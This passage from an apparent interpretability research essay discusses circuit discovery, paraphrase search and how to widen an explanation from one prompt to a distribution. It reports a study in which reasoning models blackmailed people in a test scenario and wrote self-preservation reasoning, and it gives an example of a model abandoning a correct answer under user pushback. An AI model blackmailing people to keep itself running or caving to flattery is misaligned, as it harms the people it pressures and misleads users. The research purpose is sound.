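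Wu and Barez illustrate the measure with three marketing questions from MMLU. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other options.

| | Model, clean prompt | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | $\Phi$ | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Second question | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
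| Third question | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

The limits stop a question with a tiny denominator from dominating an average. However, the first and third circuits both get 0, even though the first differs from the model by 0.14 and the third by 1.09, so the absolute gap is still worth reporting.

Wu and Barez first tried EAP-IG on single sentences. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges (about 3% of the total) found on one indirect object sentence recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit found by averaging over the dataset recovered roughly 65% of the performance on the dataset. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients on single prompts and to the method scoring edges one at a time, although edges work in combination. Averaging reduces the influence of edges that score highly on only a few sentences.

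However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a mean of scores for individual sentences, while the second uses overall performance, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Scoring the averaged circuit on each sentence separately would show how much of its advantage remains.

Wu and Barez search over paraphrases to find better query circuits. They have GPT-4o write nine rewordings of each MMLU question, compute edge scores separately for the original and each rewording, and build ten circuits of the same size. They then run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

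In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the selected circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to do as well when it used only the original question. Averaging the scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging gave too little weight to edges that matter only for the original. These results support the case for local explanations. But because 0.6 is an average, some circuits may match the model almost perfectly while others fail, so it doesn't mean that each circuit explains 60% of an answer. Random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on these questions, which makes that range a better baseline than 0.

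### Does a circuit found on a paraphrase explain the original prompt?

In one sense it does, because the edges belong to the model and the researchers test the circuit on the original question. If it works there, it doesn't matter which wording it came from. The high scores also don't come just from picking the best of ten attempts. When Wu and Barez picked the best of ten random circuits for astronomy questions, the NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

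They also have evidence that circuits with a higher NDF identify more useful parts of the model. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they compared the best and worst of ten circuits. Switching off gender-related features found in the best circuit reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, versus 0.23 for the worst.

But a circuit that can reproduce an answer isn't necessarily the one the model used. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's study of subject-verb agreement showed that a poor circuit can match the model on one prompt by accident, and choosing the highest of ten scores makes such accidents more likely. Testing the rest of the model without the circuit doesn't show whether the model used that circuit either, because the rest of the model scored low for every search method, including those that found poor circuits.

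Different versions of a prompt also give quite different circuits. On indirect object identification, circuits from a sentence and its paraphrases had an average Jaccard index of about 0.3, so two circuits of equal size share fewer than half of their edges. For one sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits with 500 edges each: the averaged circuit, the sentence's own and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, and another 23 appeared in every circuit except the sentence's own. The shared edges are good candidates for a common mechanism, but identifying them required comparing circuits from more than one prompt.

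For this task, the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, with different names. For MMLU they were real rewordings, but adding random noise to the original edge scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, though less reliably. Part of the benefit may therefore come from trying several similar circuits rather than from preserving the prompt's meaning.

A selected circuit shows that a small set of edges is enough to approximate the answer to the original question, but not that the model relied only on this set. The search that found the circuit also already used a small prompt distribution. A researcher can check for coincidence by testing the circuit on paraphrases that the search did not use. If the circuit fails on them, it may still be specific to the original wording rather than a coincidence, but this needs separate evidence, such as the effect of changing the circuit's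 activations on the original prompt.

### From one token to a whole transcript

Query circuits and attribution graphs each explain a single output token, whereas an incident often involves pages of text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how sentences in a long transcript affect the outcome. They used four models that write out their reasoning before acting, in a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had used the same kind of resampling to study which sentences determine whether a solution is correct.

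Some of the blackmail transcripts contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues replaced such sentences and kept resampling until the idea no longer returned later in the text, but the distribution of outcomes hardly changed. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read only one of these transcripts would probably take self-preservation to be the motive. A reason stated in a transcript can therefore be a poor guide to why the model acted, though this result covers only one scenario and the written reasoning, not the activations.

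### Objections to defining behaviors over distributions

Researchers can influence the result through their choice of distribution, but if they report separate rates for simple doubts and appeals to experts, readers can apply their own weights. Researchers who use a single prompt also make this choice, since they put all the weight on one wording, and they still have to choose a corrupted prompt and an output to explain. If the prompt comes from a real incident, the researcher doesn't choose it, but the result applies only to that incident.

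The mean over a set of prompts hides the worst case, but the same data also give the highest value and the upper percentiles. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behavior, then uses the largest of these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows as a model answers more queries. The forecast assumes that the test queries resemble future ones, so even a claim about the worst case depends on a distribution. A researcher who finds a rare failure this way still needs a single-prompt method to explain it.

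The most practical objection to explaining many prompts is the time it takes, most of which is human labor. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computing an attribution graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, so a hundred graphs would take a few hours at most. But Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a hundred graphs would take 300 hours. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, but a full analysis takes much longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the labor by grouping features automatically.

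Researchers can avoid most of this work by studying one graph closely, deriving a prediction from it and testing the prediction on the other 99 prompts. Each test changes the same activations and doesn't require interpreting another graph. The search over paraphrases is also practical for a modest set of prompts, since it took 132 seconds per astronomy question, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG on the original question alone. If even this takes too long, researchers can study fewer prompts and make a narrower claim.

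### Widening from one transcript

Suppose a model correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model changes its answer to Sydney. A researcher can widen the investigation in five stages, each supporting a broader claim than the last.

1. **Save the transcript, the model version and the settings.** The researcher can claim that the model dropped a correct answer in this conversation, and therefore that the behavior is possible. The transcript doesn't show how often it happens.

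2. **Resample the reply.** A hundred new replies to the same conversation give a rate for this prompt. If the model gives in 97 times, something about the prompt nearly always leads to the wrong answer. If it gives in four times, the original transcript was an unlucky draw. As with Model A earlier, the activations at the end of the prompt can then explain the probability of about 4%, but not why this particular reply was one of the four. Resampling from later points in the reply shows where the wrong answer became likely.

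3. **Trace the output and intervene.** The researcher makes a graph or circuit for the token where the answer changes, then alters the relevant activations in the original model. If this restores "Canberra", the researcher can claim that these activations affect the answer on this prompt. They may not be the only cause, and they may play no role on other prompts.

4. **Test near variants, changing one thing at a time.** The variants can include another trivia question, a paraphrase of the objection, an appeal to an expert and a neutral remark. The researcher applies the same intervention to each. Where it works, the claim extends to that variant. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) took a small step of this kind. It traced why a reasoning model writes "Wait", and found qualitatively similar graphs in other settings, including one where a typo seemed to confuse the model.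 The behavior rate among near variants is not an estimate for ordinary use. The researcher chose the original conversation because the model failed in it, so similar conversations probably have more failures than usual.

5. **Draw new prompts from a stated distribution.** The researcher leaves out the original incident, measures the behavior rate and runs the full sequence of tests, including held-out templates. This supports a claim about how often the model gives in across that distribution and how much of the behavior the mechanism accounts for. If the mechanism accounts for only a few of the failures, the explanation of the Canberra conversation can still be correct, but the other failures need explanations of their own.
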